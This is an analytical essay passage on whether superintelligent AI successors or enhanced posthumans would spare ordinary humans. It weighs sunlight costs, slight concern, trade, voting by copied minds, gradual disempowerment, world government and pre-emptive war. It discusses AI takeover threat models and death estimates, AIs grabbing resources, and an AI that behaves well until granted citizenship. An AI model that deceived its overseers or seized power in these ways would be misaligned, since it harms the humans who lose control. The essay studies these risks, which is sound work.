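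Even a moral claim that everyone accepts protects the weak only if the strong act on it. In 1537 Pope Paul III declared that Native Americans were truly human and must not lose their liberty or property, even if they were not Christians. Spain's New Laws of 1542 banned enslaving them. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce the laws, and the crown repealed one of the provisions they hated most. The settlers could resist without refuting the Pope's argument because they were armed and the crown was across an ocean.

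### The price of sunlight

Successors might leave people alone without any moral theory if doing so cost them almost nothing. Seen from the sun, the Earth is a tiny disc. A planet of radius *r* at distance *d* intercepts a share of the sun's output equal to

(*r* / 2*d*)².

The Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres from the sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light. Successors that surrounded the sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose less than a billionth of their energy. Some people who want to speed up AI development infer that superintelligences would have no reason to trouble us, because the solar system is so large.

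Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2024 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight just because it could easily do without it. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, would be $77. Arnault could easily afford to give $77 to any particular stranger, but a stranger would be foolish to count on it. He could pay that much for only about 2.2 billion different things before he ran out of money, and there are far more things he could spend it on. He would give the money to that stranger only if he wanted to for some reason of his own.

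This seems right as an answer to the argument it addresses. Yudkowsky grants that a superintelligence that did care about people could look after them using very few of its resources. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Growing food wastes most of the light it uses, so the actual requirement would be higher, but still a small fraction of what the planet receives. The way to keep people alive with the fewest resources might therefore be to house them somewhere compact and take the rest of the Earth. They would survive, but would have hardly any say in what happened.

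Leaving a gap in the collectors might not be enough to spare the Earth, because the stronger side might want to take the sun apart. Jessica Taylor's 2025 essay *On Eating the Sun* treats the sun as a store of matter and energy for building computers, since it holds most of the mass within four light years. Successors who dismantled it could still light the Earth with a lamp. To replace the Earth's sunlight for a billion years, they would have to convert about three parts in a hundred trillion of the sun's mass into energy. Fusion releases less than 1% of the energy in its fuel's mass, so a fusion lamp would need about four parts in a trillion of the sun's mass as fuel. The successors would also have to keep the Earth from drifting away, but sparing it would still take very little of their resources.

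A successor could lose more by delaying its growth than by giving up the Earth's sunlight. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach, and the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the region a civilisation could ever affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. A successor that held back its growth for two years while it moved people to safety would lose about as large a share of its prospects as one that gave up the Earth's sunlight for ever. That loss would still be small for a single power with no competitors, but a successor in a race with others might lose everything in those two years.

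### Would slight concern be enough?

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether successors would care at all. In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a reader agreed that superintelligences with no concern for people would not leave them any sunlight, but asked for an answer to AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's reasons for expecting some concern. Christiano had argued in 2023 that humans care at least slightly about what weaker agents want, even when those agents can do nothing for them. People usually harm animals because they get something out of it. Minds trained on human behaviour might well be similar, and a very small part of their concern would then be enough for people to be spared.

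How small depends on the form the concern takes. Suppose that a successor would give up a share *w* of its income to see humanity survive, and that survival costs a share *e*. It spares people if

*w* > *e*.

With *e* at 4.5 parts in ten billion, a successor willing to give up a billionth of its income for human survival would spare people. But if it values each unit of human wellbeing at a fixed rate, and each unit of other minds' wellbeing at a higher one, it does best by giving people nothing, because every watt produces more value elsewhere. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, enough to run roughly 10¹⁶ of the 16-watt uploads that Hanson described, or more than a million for each living person. A successor that cares strictly and impartially about all minds might therefore not spare people, even though one with a mild fondness for them might.

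The stronger side could also care about the weaker and still harm it. People who love dogs have bred pugs that struggle to breathe, and a successor that liked humans might prefer an improved version of them. Christiano replies that he means concern for what weaker agents themselves want, and they would not want such treatment. That kind of concern would protect them much better, but it is more specific than fondness.

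In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) tries to make human welfare part of an AI's self-interest. He proposes that an AI should care about each being's wellbeing in proportion to how much of the AI's identity that being carries. Identity here is a pattern of information, including memories, and beings who hold the same piece split the credit for it equally. Suppose an AI's pattern contains 1,000 units of information, and 100 of them are memories of ten years' work with the town's doctor, which only the two of them hold. The doctor gets credit for 50 units, so her wellbeing has a weight of 5%. Another 600 units are general knowledge that ten billion minds share. A stranger who shares only that knowledge has a weight of 0.000000006%, so the doctor's weight is about 800 million times greater.

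Hendrycks predicts that highly capable AIs will tend to care in this way, and he recommends that people build long, distinctive histories with them. But the formula protects even the doctor less than it seems to. If she dies, the credit for the shared memories passes to the AI alone. The total falls only if she was better off than the AI, or if she carried part of its history that it had not recorded. Hendrycks therefore stresses that the shared history must not be redundant, which would be difficult with an AI that had a perfect memory. People who had never worked with an AI would have to rely on being friends with the doctor.

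In April 2023 Christiano gave a 22% chance that AI would take over and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of a takeover. Those figures imply that most people would survive in about half of takeovers. In September 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of living people on average, with about a 25% chance of killing everyone. He expected some of the deaths to come from the takeover itself, before the AIs were in a position to be kind. Yudkowsky considers extinction close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. All of these are personal judgements about AIs that do not yet exist, and even the hopeful ones estimate only survival, which could include life in captivity.

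### How many successors have to care?

Yudkowsky expects at least some successors to want all the sunlight they can get. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Customers pay for minds that persist on hard problems, and he thinks the same persistence leads a mind to seek more resources. He compares such minds to the chess program Stockfish, which defends every pawn without feeling anything, because keeping pawns helps it win. A lazy AI might also build an energetic one to do its work.

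If some successors care about people and others don't, the outcome depends on how they allocate sunlight. If they kept property rights among themselves, they could buy and sell sunlight, and one that cared about people could buy the Earth's share. A successor with a billionth of their combined income would have to spend a little under half of its own income to do this, so one sympathetic successor among millions would be enough. If instead any successor could put collectors wherever there was room, a single indifferent one could darken the Earth unless the others stopped it. Neither Yudkowsky's comparison with a single billionaire nor Christiano's point about slight concern settles which of these situations is more likely.

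### Could people pay their own way?

People might instead try to buy the light themselves. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the imaginary country of Freedonia needs six hours to make ten hot dogs and four hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs ten hours for either batch. To make thirty hot dogs and thirty buns each without trading, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps thirty of them for fifteen of Sylvania's hot dogs, the hours fall to 25 and 45.

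Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If it could save three hours by clearing the Sylvanians off their land and farming it with machines, it would gain more by doing that. Ricardo's rule compares trade only with leaving the other country alone, not with taking what it has. The United States had more than twenty million horses around 1915 and about three million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but for most of them the work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

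People could buy the Earth's sunlight through trade only if they used it to produce goods the successors valued more than what the successors could produce with it themselves. Ordinary labour would almost certainly fail this test if an upload can think for a year on about 1/1,600 of the energy a human needs. Only goods that nobody else could supply might pass, such as conversation with an original human, if any successor wanted it. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he wanted it and could not get it more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, a successor that had recorded enough conversations could probably make its own instead of buying them from humans.

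Greenblatt has a stranger kind of trade in mind as well. Nobody yet knows whether humans or misaligned AIs will end up in control. If humans do, they could spend a little of their wealth on whatever the AI that might have won would have wanted, on condition that it would have spared them. An AI that reasoned about the bargain from before the outcome was known would gain from accepting if

*q* × *y* > (1 − *q*) × *e*,

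where *q* is the chance that humans win, *y* is the share of their wealth they would pay and *e* is the cost of sparing them. At even odds, a *y* of one billionth would do. If humans had only a 1% chance of winning, they would need to offer about 45 billionths, still a trifling sum.

The sacrifice required is no obstacle, but the bargain depends on two conditions that may not hold. Humans would have to predict what an AI would have done if it had won, accurately enough to reward it. An AI that did win would have to honour the terms even though doing so could no longer benefit it in the world it was actually in. Some decision theorists think a rational agent would do so, because agents with that policy do better on average. Others think it should take the sunlight. People's lives would depend on which view the AI followed, although it might be more cautious if it was unsure whether it was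 being tested.

### When the successors are surpassed

Successors may later meet beings that surpass them. If so, they would benefit from a general rule that the strong protect those who came before them, and they might follow it by protecting people so that others would protect them. This argument is attractive because it appeals to successors' interests and does not assume they are kind.

It can work, at least on paper. Let every generation of successors follow the rule "spare your predecessors, unless they failed to spare theirs". A generation that breaks the rule gains *e*, the small amount it would have cost to spare its predecessors. It may later lose *V*, everything it has, when a stronger generation treats it as a rule-breaker. If *q* is the chance that such a generation arrives and follows the rule, obeying pays when

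*q* × *V* > *e*.

If *V* is its whole income and *e* is 4.5 parts in ten billion, it would obey even if it thought the chance of a law-abiding successor was one in a billion. Punishing rule-breakers doesn't take much resolve either, because the punisher keeps their property.

Victims cannot punish anyone, so each generation spares the weaker ones only because it fears the next. The next enforces this rule only because it fears the one after that. Suppose everyone knows the twentieth generation will be the last, because physics allows nothing better. The twentieth has nothing to fear and takes whatever it likes from the nineteenth. The nineteenth expects this, so it has no reason to spare the eighteenth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the first successors, who have no reason to spare people. If nobody knows which generation will be last, the rule can survive,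 because each might still be surpassed.

The rule would have to hold in every generation, however. If each generation had a 1% chance of concluding that it could safely break the rule, people would have about an even chance of lasting 69 generations. That would take more than 1,700 years at the pace of human generations, but only about 17 years at four generations a year, which is nearer the pace of new AI models. A generation that wrongly thought it could safely break the rule would be as dangerous as one that was right, because its punishment would come too late for the people it had dispossessed.

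Successors might also have safer ways to protect themselves. One that designs the next generation can try to build loyalty into it and, if that works, doesn't need a rule that also protects people. One that can improve its own program as it runs might never have a successor. Both would reduce *q*, or more exactly the difference that sparing people makes to how others later treat the successor. But these plans could fail, and a successor that remembered how its makers had failed to control it might think the rule worth keeping as insurance.

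The rule might also leave people out. A generation could protect only machine predecessors, or only those above some level of intelligence, and the next could accept that version without any risk to itself. Excluding people would save little money. If each generation used a thousand times as much energy as the one before, sparing all its predecessors would cost it about 0.1% of its income. Nearly all of that would go to the most recent ones, and people would cost the least. But later generations would have little reason to insist on including people, since a promise that covered only advanced minds would protect those generations just as well.

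Under the rule as stated, people would also have to answer for how they have treated their own weaker evolutionary relatives. The evidence about the Neanderthals is unclear, but people have clearly harmed chimpanzees by hunting them, clearing their forests and, for decades, infecting them with human diseases in medical experiments. Several countries have since stopped the experiments, mostly without expecting a stronger species to judge them.

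## Could shared laws and institutions protect both?

Chimpanzees had no part in making the laws that ended those experiments, but unenhanced people already run the states in which the first successors will appear. While they still have enough votes, they could pass laws that bind both groups. James Hughes proposed a programme of this kind in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), where he also attacked Hanson's upload economy.

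### Citizenship without species

Hughes would give citizenship to persons of any species. As he now describes the book, its test was how sentient a being was and whether it could run its own life and act as a citizen. He had in mind enhanced humans, apes with artificially raised intelligence, and machine minds that met the same standard. Under this rule, an enhanced woman and her unenhanced neighbour would each have one vote, and neither could lose it by choosing or refusing enhancement.

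The democratic state would also regulate enhancements and help people get them. Hughes, in *Beyond the Human Race and Human Racism*, describes this as a continuation of the campaign for universal healthcare, which would one day have to bring cheap longevity drugs and brain implants to rural villages. He suspects that unmodified people would side with whoever wanted wider access, against the companies and governments that denied it, rather than see posthumans as their opponents.

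Wide access to embryo selection might be affordable. Choosing the best of ten embryos costs about $40,000, so offering it for each of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States every year would cost about $145 billion, or less than 3% of what Americans spend on health. That could stop the rich from using embryo selection to become a separate class. It would not help people already born, and it would probably speed up the absorption of the unenhanced population, because it is harder to refuse something the neighbours get free than to go without something few can afford. Equal citizenship would protect people who still refused for as long as an enhanced majority regarded them as equals.

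### An immigration policy for machines

In his October 2026 essay, Hughes keeps this programme for enhanced humans but wants "a conservative immigration policy for machines". Mammalian minds occupy only a small region of the space of possible minds, and machine minds could lie far outside it. He thinks an elephant with enhanced intelligence would be much more likely to fit into human society than a machine would. He therefore argues that a democratic state should decide whether and how AIs with wills of their own emerge. If they do, the state should examine their values and behaviour and extend their legal rights as they earn its trust.

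Hughes takes part of his standard from Agar, his old opponent. By this standard, a society should recognise beings willing to live with it in rough equality, under moral codes that each side can understand. It need not let newcomers murder or subjugate its existing members. Hughes sees the irony, because he favours very open immigration for humans. He says the cases differ because people know what a human migrant is, whereas even the makers of AI admit they don't know what they have made.

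His caution is reasonable, but machines differ from migrants in important ways. Admitting a human migrant adds one resident, while a machine that is made a citizen can be copied and may become a million identical residents by the end of the month. The state would therefore have to control copying as well as entry. It would also struggle to examine the applicants, since a machine that wanted citizenship would have a reason to behave well until it got it.

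Uploads fit the policy even less well, because an upload starts out as a citizen. If she keeps her vote when she moves into a computer, she becomes software without passing any border control. If she loses it, the state has taken away her citizenship because of what her mind runs on, which is the kind of discrimination *Citizen Cyborg* opposed.

Hughes adds that billionaires already have superhuman powers over law, surveillance and information, and regard their interests as separate from everyone else's. This makes his programme look harder to carry out, because it relies on democratic states to control superintelligent machines, and by his own account those states are failing to control billionaires.

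### Who counts as competent?

Equal citizenship could fail even if everyone agreed that the unenhanced had full moral status. Children have full moral status, but they cannot vote, sign most contracts or refuse to go to school. In "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement" (2009), the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether equal civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental abilities. Courts already appoint guardians for some adults with severe cognitive disabilities, to save them from ruinous mistakes. If people of ordinary intelligence may do this to those who reason much less well, an enhanced majority would apparently be justified in doing the same to people of ordinary intelligence.

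A threshold of competence protects people's right to manage their own affairs only if society keeps those affairs simple enough for them. Someone who understands a mortgage well enough to avoid ruin gains little by understanding it better, so a cleverer neighbour has no claim to manage that person's money. Today's mortgages are roughly within the reach of ordinary adults because ordinary adults have to sign them. An enhanced majority might write contracts, tax codes and medical consent forms that suited its own members, and most unenhanced people would then be unable to manage their affairs.

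A crude calculation shows how far the line could move. Suppose a society makes its paperwork just easy enough for all but the lowest-scoring 2% or so of its adults. If the average IQ is 100, the line falls at about 70. If an enhanced majority averaged 150, with the same spread, and designed the paperwork for itself, the line would rise to about 120, and 91% of unenhanced people would fall below it. No court decides competence by IQ alone, but any test set to the majority's abilities would shift in the same way.

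The comparison with children is also incomplete. Adults restrict children partly because children will grow up, and most people later endorse at least some of what their parents made them do. An unenhanced adult of fifty, however, would stay a ward until she died unless she agreed to enhancement.

Enhanced citizens could avoid this result by keeping some institutions simple, much as cities build ramps for people who cannot use stairs. The 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises disabled people's legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to support them in using it. An unenhanced person might likewise sign a difficult contract with an adviser's help, though she would then depend on whoever had trained the adviser.

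People have good reason to distrust competence tests when those who set them gain from the result. Several American states once required voters to pass literacy tests, and officials used them to turn away black citizens, including many who could read. Congress suspended the tests in much of the South in 1965. An enhanced majority might be more honest, but unenhanced people who failed a test could find it hard to tell whether it was fair, because judging it would take the same abilities as passing it.

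### One mind, one vote

Even if the unenhanced kept their votes, successors could outnumber them. Suppose that one million uploads gain the vote in a world of eight billion people, that each copy counts as a new citizen, and that the number of uploads grows tenfold every year. For simplicity, assume that every human can vote, including children. There would be ten million uploads after one year, a hundred million after two, a billion after three and ten billion after four, which is more than the eight billion human voters.

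| What the bloc could do by itself | Members it needs | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Decide an election in which people split 52 to 48 | 320 million | 2 years 6 months |
| Outvote all of humanity | 8 billion | 3 years 11 months |
| Reach a two-thirds majority | 16 billion | 4 years 2 months |
| Reach a three-quarters majority | 24 billion | 4 years 5 months |

Requiring a larger majority for constitutional changes, the usual protection for minorities, would give people only a few more months. The power supply might not limit the bloc's size either, since eight billion of Hanson's 16-watt uploads would use less than 1% of the power humanity uses now.

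In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), humans reach a similar position even though no one plans to capture elections. Robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons and promise to give their earnings to charity. They soon do almost all the work, then become most of the consumers and finally most of the voters.

Shulman and Bostrom test remedies by asking what people would accept if they could multiply as easily as software. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely set limits. They might allocate permits by quota, or require parents to post a bond that would cover the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably stop them from winning elections that way, for example by making each person share one vote with all her copies. Shulman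 and Bostrom think such rules could be fair to digital minds because they would apply to anyone with the same powers. Moravec's settlement, in which only humans vote, looks much worse by that standard.

Sharing votes would keep the bloc at one million votes however many members it had, but each of ten billion copies would get only a ten-thousandth of a vote. That seems fair for a copy made last week to win an election, but less fair for one that has lived separately for forty years and disagrees with her original. Human children get whole votes when they grow up, but making copies wait eighteen years for theirs would only delay the bloc's taking power. A quota that let the bloc's votes grow by only 1% a year would work better, because the bloc would need about nine hundred years to reach eight billion votes. Sharing would also be difficult to apply to machine successors, because many of them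 would have no original voter to share with.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve human rights and will design later minds to want the same. People might object to this as they would to genetically engineering a child to be loyal. Shulman and Bostrom answer that programmers have to give a mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's preferences to chance, and that a preference for respecting humans need not cause inner conflict. This remedy would still need limits on copying. If 1% of the minds lacked the preference and their numbers doubled each year relative to the rest, they would be the majority within seven years.

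These arrangements would aim for a compromise over resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that get far more wellbeing from it, and giving humans 0.01% and the digital minds the rest. To someone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. To humans it might be over 90% as good as having everything, because the economy would have grown so much. If it grew ten thousandfold, 0.01% of it would equal today's entire economy. Both sides could sensibly agree to this in advance, but the agreement would be hard to keep once one side could take the other's share.

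### What states need citizens for

Humans could also keep the vote but lose their influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A government that wants a productive economy has to educate its people, and educated people are harder to rule without their consent. South Korea and Taiwan invested heavily in schools under authoritarian governments and later became democracies.

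AI could weaken this dependence without any machine disobeying an order. Firms would replace workers to keep up with competitors, and governments would automate their armies and offices to keep up with rival states. Tax revenue would come increasingly from AI companies. Citizens could still vote, but ministers would rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, and think it could become irreversible and even end in human extinction.

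They compare such governments to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so can give taxpayers less attention. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, takes the comparison too far by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a good deal of oil money on their citizens while giving them little political power. Moravec chose the Gulf states as a model of comfortable retirement for this reason. They are better evidence that people can become dependent on a government they don't control than that they would starve.

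Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and has remained one. It put much of the revenue into a public fund. Being a democracy before the money arrives may therefore matter more than where the money comes from, which supports *Position*'s recommendation that governments pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to.

A government may not change its behaviour just because humans pay a smaller share of its taxes. Suppose citizens pay 80 a year in taxes, and rulers would gain 15 by ending elections but lose a quarter of the citizens' taxes, or 20, to unrest. They keep the elections. If automation cuts citizens' taxes to 20, unrest would cost the rulers only 5, and elections are in danger. But if citizens still pay 80 while AI companies pay another 8,000, rulers would still lose 20 to gain 15, even though citizens now provide only about 1% of the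 revenue. The danger from lost taxes is greatest if human earnings fall in absolute terms, as Hanson expects and Restrepo does not.

Automated armies would be dangerous in either case, because they would make unrest easier to suppress. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and the coup collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which machines that obeyed every order would have done. AI surveillance might also let a government arrest organisers before a protest began.

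Attempts to protect people in one way can leave them weaker in another. If a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend on the government for food while it no longer depends on their work. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy onto the state. The same objection applies to the basic income that Hughes defended against Hanson. If citizens each owned an equal stake in the capital, the government would have less power over them, as long as courts protected that stake.

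### Would people notice in time?

The argument from dependence explains much of why states look after people, but not all of it. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. Pensioners vote, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Unenhanced people would have some of the same protection while enhanced voters had unenhanced relatives. They would lose most of it once those relatives had died, because later enhanced voters would not expect to become unenhanced themselves.

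*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a proposal to let AIs act through their own companies, and considers the objection that these companies would accumulate wealth and hasten human disempowerment. It answers that taxes could redistribute the wealth, perhaps with less distortion than taxes on humans, since an AI may not value leisure. It adds that humans could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The point about taxes is a fair answer to the concern about wealth. The point about politics assumes that votes would still influence a state that no longer needs the voters, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

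*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. Humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an AI that really shared their aims might give them more effective control. A town might get better water from an AI engineer than from its council. The essay also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerge, and rates gradual disempowerment as about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of human power. That figure is a guess, but the point about delegation is sound, since people already hand decisions to surgeons and pilots without losing control of their lives.

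Patients who depend on surgeons keep control because they can change surgeons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence and having no realistic way to get it back. People can depend on machines without being permanently disempowered. A council that let an AI run its waterworks could still dismiss the AI if it kept engineers who ran the plant by hand for one week a year. If the council had let its engineers go, it could still vote to dismiss the AI, but doing so would cut off the water supply.

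Keeping such engineers costs money every year and brings no visible benefit until something goes wrong, so competition would pressure councils to stop. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss while people can still reverse it, through indicators such as the AI share of national income, the fraction of large corporate decisions AIs make, and the complexity of legislation. They also suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at machine speed, and legal limits on what AIs may own or decide. They expect such limits to be stopgaps, since a country that adopted them alone might fall behind. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

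*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt. But progress could still cause disempowerment if it stopped after machines became able to do most of the work that states now need from people.

### Taxing the winners

If competition between countries defeats local protections, a single authority over all countries might succeed. Bostrom thinks only such an authority could control evolutionary selection. He calls it a singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of leading powers. A shared moral code would also count if it included an effective means of enforcement.

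Bostrom's singleton could subsidise the less competitive minds and tax the more competitive ones. It would not have to ban the latter, many of which would be useful. Private charity would probably be too small, because each person who wanted the less competitive minds to survive would leave the expense to others.

The necessary tax is easy to calculate. Let the protected group own a share *s* of all wealth. If its wealth grows at a rate *b* on its own and the competitors' wealth at a faster rate *a*, a government can keep the shares constant by taxing the competitors' gains at

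*s* × (1 − *b*/*a*)

and giving the proceeds to the protected group. If people owned a thousandth of all wealth and their own investments earned nothing, the tax would be 0.1%.

Bostrom objects that if this were left to separate countries, a country that protected less productive minds would grow more slowly than its rivals and eventually lose to them. In this model, the protective country's growth rate is lower than an unprotective rival's by the same percentage as the tax. The table shows how much larger than the protective country the rival is after doubling 44 times, from humanity's present energy use to the sun's whole output. The table also includes the playful uploads from Bostrom's selection scenarios, who double every eleven days, while uploads who only work double every ten.

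| Whom the country protects | Their share of wealth | Tax on competitors' gains | The rival's size at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unenhanced people with no growth of their own | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.03 times as large |
| Playful uploads | 10% | 0.9% | 1.3 times |
| Playful uploads | 50% | 4.5% | 4 times |
| Unenhanced people with no growth of their own | 50% | 50% | About 4 million times |

Bostrom's argument is therefore strong if less competitive minds are to hold much of the world's wealth, but weak if they are to hold only a small, constant share. A country could keep its unenhanced citizens rich throughout the boom and end up 3% smaller than a rival that had abandoned them. Rivals might still use a narrow lead in a war, and protecting people might also require leaving valuable land or sunlight unused. The tax also wouldn't help unenhanced people in countries that didn't levy it.

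### A ruler nobody can replace

A singleton could protect people everywhere, but Bostrom acknowledges that creating one might make a global and permanent tyranny more likely. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a regime might last. Its people would have no outside world to compare it with. It could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and a ruler who wants only to stay in power can easily follow the rule "Avoid all change."

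How much time the world spends under tyranny depends on how often good government returns. Suppose a world government has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny in any century. If a tyranny has a 30% chance of ending per century, the world spends about a quarter of its time under one. If a tyranny can never end, there is a 65% chance that the world will be under one after ten centuries, and near certainty in the long run. Past tyrannies ended when rulers died, when soldiers changed sides or when foreign armies arrived. A tyrannical world government would face no foreign armies, and if it had machine soldiers and a ruler who did not age, it would not face the other two threats either.

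A world government could harm unenhanced people without being cruel. Even a government that most of their successors liked might decide that subsidizing unenhanced people was a waste and stop. They would then have no other country to move to that still paid the subsidy.

### Choosing without a world government

Assadi examines whether humanity could control its future in some other way. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world somewhere that almost no one would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it. The hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

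Assadi describes three conditions that might prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defence),

where each of the later probabilities assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who put them at 70%, 60% and 70% would have to accept at least a 29% chance. To bring this minimum below 1%, with the three probabilities equal, each would have to be under about 22%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figures, and the calculation leaves out the chance that humanity dies out first, but it does show how much confidence an optimist needs.

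Cooperation without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one place every day, so everyone got a turn at the best fishing, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. Independent states have also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Several powers might similarly agree to protect their unenhanced citizens, so that none would gain by stopping. Going by the tax calculation, the temptation to cheat would be small.

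An agreement between successors and the unenhanced would be harder to keep, because one side would be growing stronger. Assadi describes the same problem between countries. Two states may agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed territory accordingly. The favoured state is then stronger and can demand more. One proposed remedy is for each side to deposit a large sum that it forfeits if it breaks the treaty. That could work as long as a neutral party was strong enough to hold the money.

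The two sides might instead build machines to enforce the treaty, but each would have to trust software the other had helped write. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to corrupt a system for inspecting nuclear warheads without making the code look suspicious. The winning program would have accepted an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Successors could presumably hide such a trick from unenhanced inspectors much more easily than one human programmer can hide it from another.

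Strong defences would let a community ignore its competitors, as remote islanders could before ships reached them. The unenhanced would benefit if they controlled the defences, or if they lived under a power that did and was willing to protect them. Because that power would be safe from attack, it could pay to protect them without worrying about a rival's 3% lead.

Even a chosen future might have no place for unenhanced people. Assadi counts a future as chosen if the dominant actors would have picked it before competition began to reshape the world. If those actors were already successors, they could choose a world without ordinary humans. Unenhanced people would have the most influence if they made the choice early and entrusted it to guardians that would not change their minds. Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems might fill this role, since they need not die and people could restore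 them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. But they would also preserve mistakes. The American constitution of 1787 required states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and guardians of this kind might have kept that requirement in force to this day.

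## Would fear cause a conflict first?

People who expected to lose their influence might attack the successors while they still had a good chance of winning. Successors who saw this coming might attack first. Such a war could start even if neither side were cruel, because each could have good reasons to fear the other.

### Slavery, slaughter or a first strike

The legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi argued in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002) that cloning could lead to such a war. A clone would only duplicate an existing person, but they expected doctors who could make one to soon try to make "better" children. If the doctors succeeded, humanity would divide much as Silver imagined. The new species, the posthumans, would probably regard ordinary humans as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter", and ordinary humans might kill the posthumans first. They therefore called species-altering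 experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

The draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would require its members to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with reproductive cells or embryos that carried deliberate heritable changes. Members would also have to regulate fertility clinics, and they could not exempt themselves from any part of the treaty. A national ban would not be enough, because scientists and laboratories can move abroad. An international body would watch for violations and denounce them publicly. Anyone who wanted to alter the species would first have to persuade the world to change the law.

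Europeans' treatment of Native Americans gives some support to the claim that superiority would lead to slaughter, but those peoples met as strangers. The first enhanced children would grow up in the homes of unenhanced parents. A first strike against them would be easiest while they were small and weak, but it is hard to imagine many people attacking young children. The forecast is more plausible for machines, which have no childhood, and for adults who enhance themselves.

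### A war over whether to build them

In *The Artilect War* (2008), Hugo de Garis predicted that humans would fight one another over machines that nobody had yet built. De Garis, a computer scientist then directing an artificial brain project in China, called these machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and expected them to have trillions of trillions of times human mental capacity. "Cosmists" would want to build them, almost as a religious duty. "Terrans" would want to stop this, for fear that artilects would exterminate humanity as a pest. "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects themselves, and the Terrans would treat them as enemies too.

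In his forecast, household robots become smarter every year until people panic. Terrans assassinate the heads of robot companies and burn down factories. Because they know they would lose any fight once artilects exist, they seize control of the world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists have followed the Terrans' arguments and have their own weapons ready. The first fighting is therefore among humans, many of them unenhanced.

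De Garis expected billions of deaths, a figure he got by extending a graph that showed one million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50–100 million in the Second. Three wars are a poor basis for a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. He also reported that his lecture audiences split about evenly over whether to build artilects, but few of those people would be willing to kill over the question.

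His account of the Terrans' reasoning is more useful. They would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of lives. Suppose they have a 60% chance of stopping the artilects, the world has eight billion people, and the attack kills five million. Counting only lives, they should attack if they think there is more than about a 0.1% chance that artilects would kill everyone. If the war instead killed two billion, the threshold would be about 36%. Terrans who underestimated how many people a war would kill might therefore start one over a slight risk.

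Countries may be more likely than ideological parties to fight a pre-emptive war, because they already have armies. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that there is a significant risk of such a war before one state develops superintelligence.

### Why promises might not prevent it

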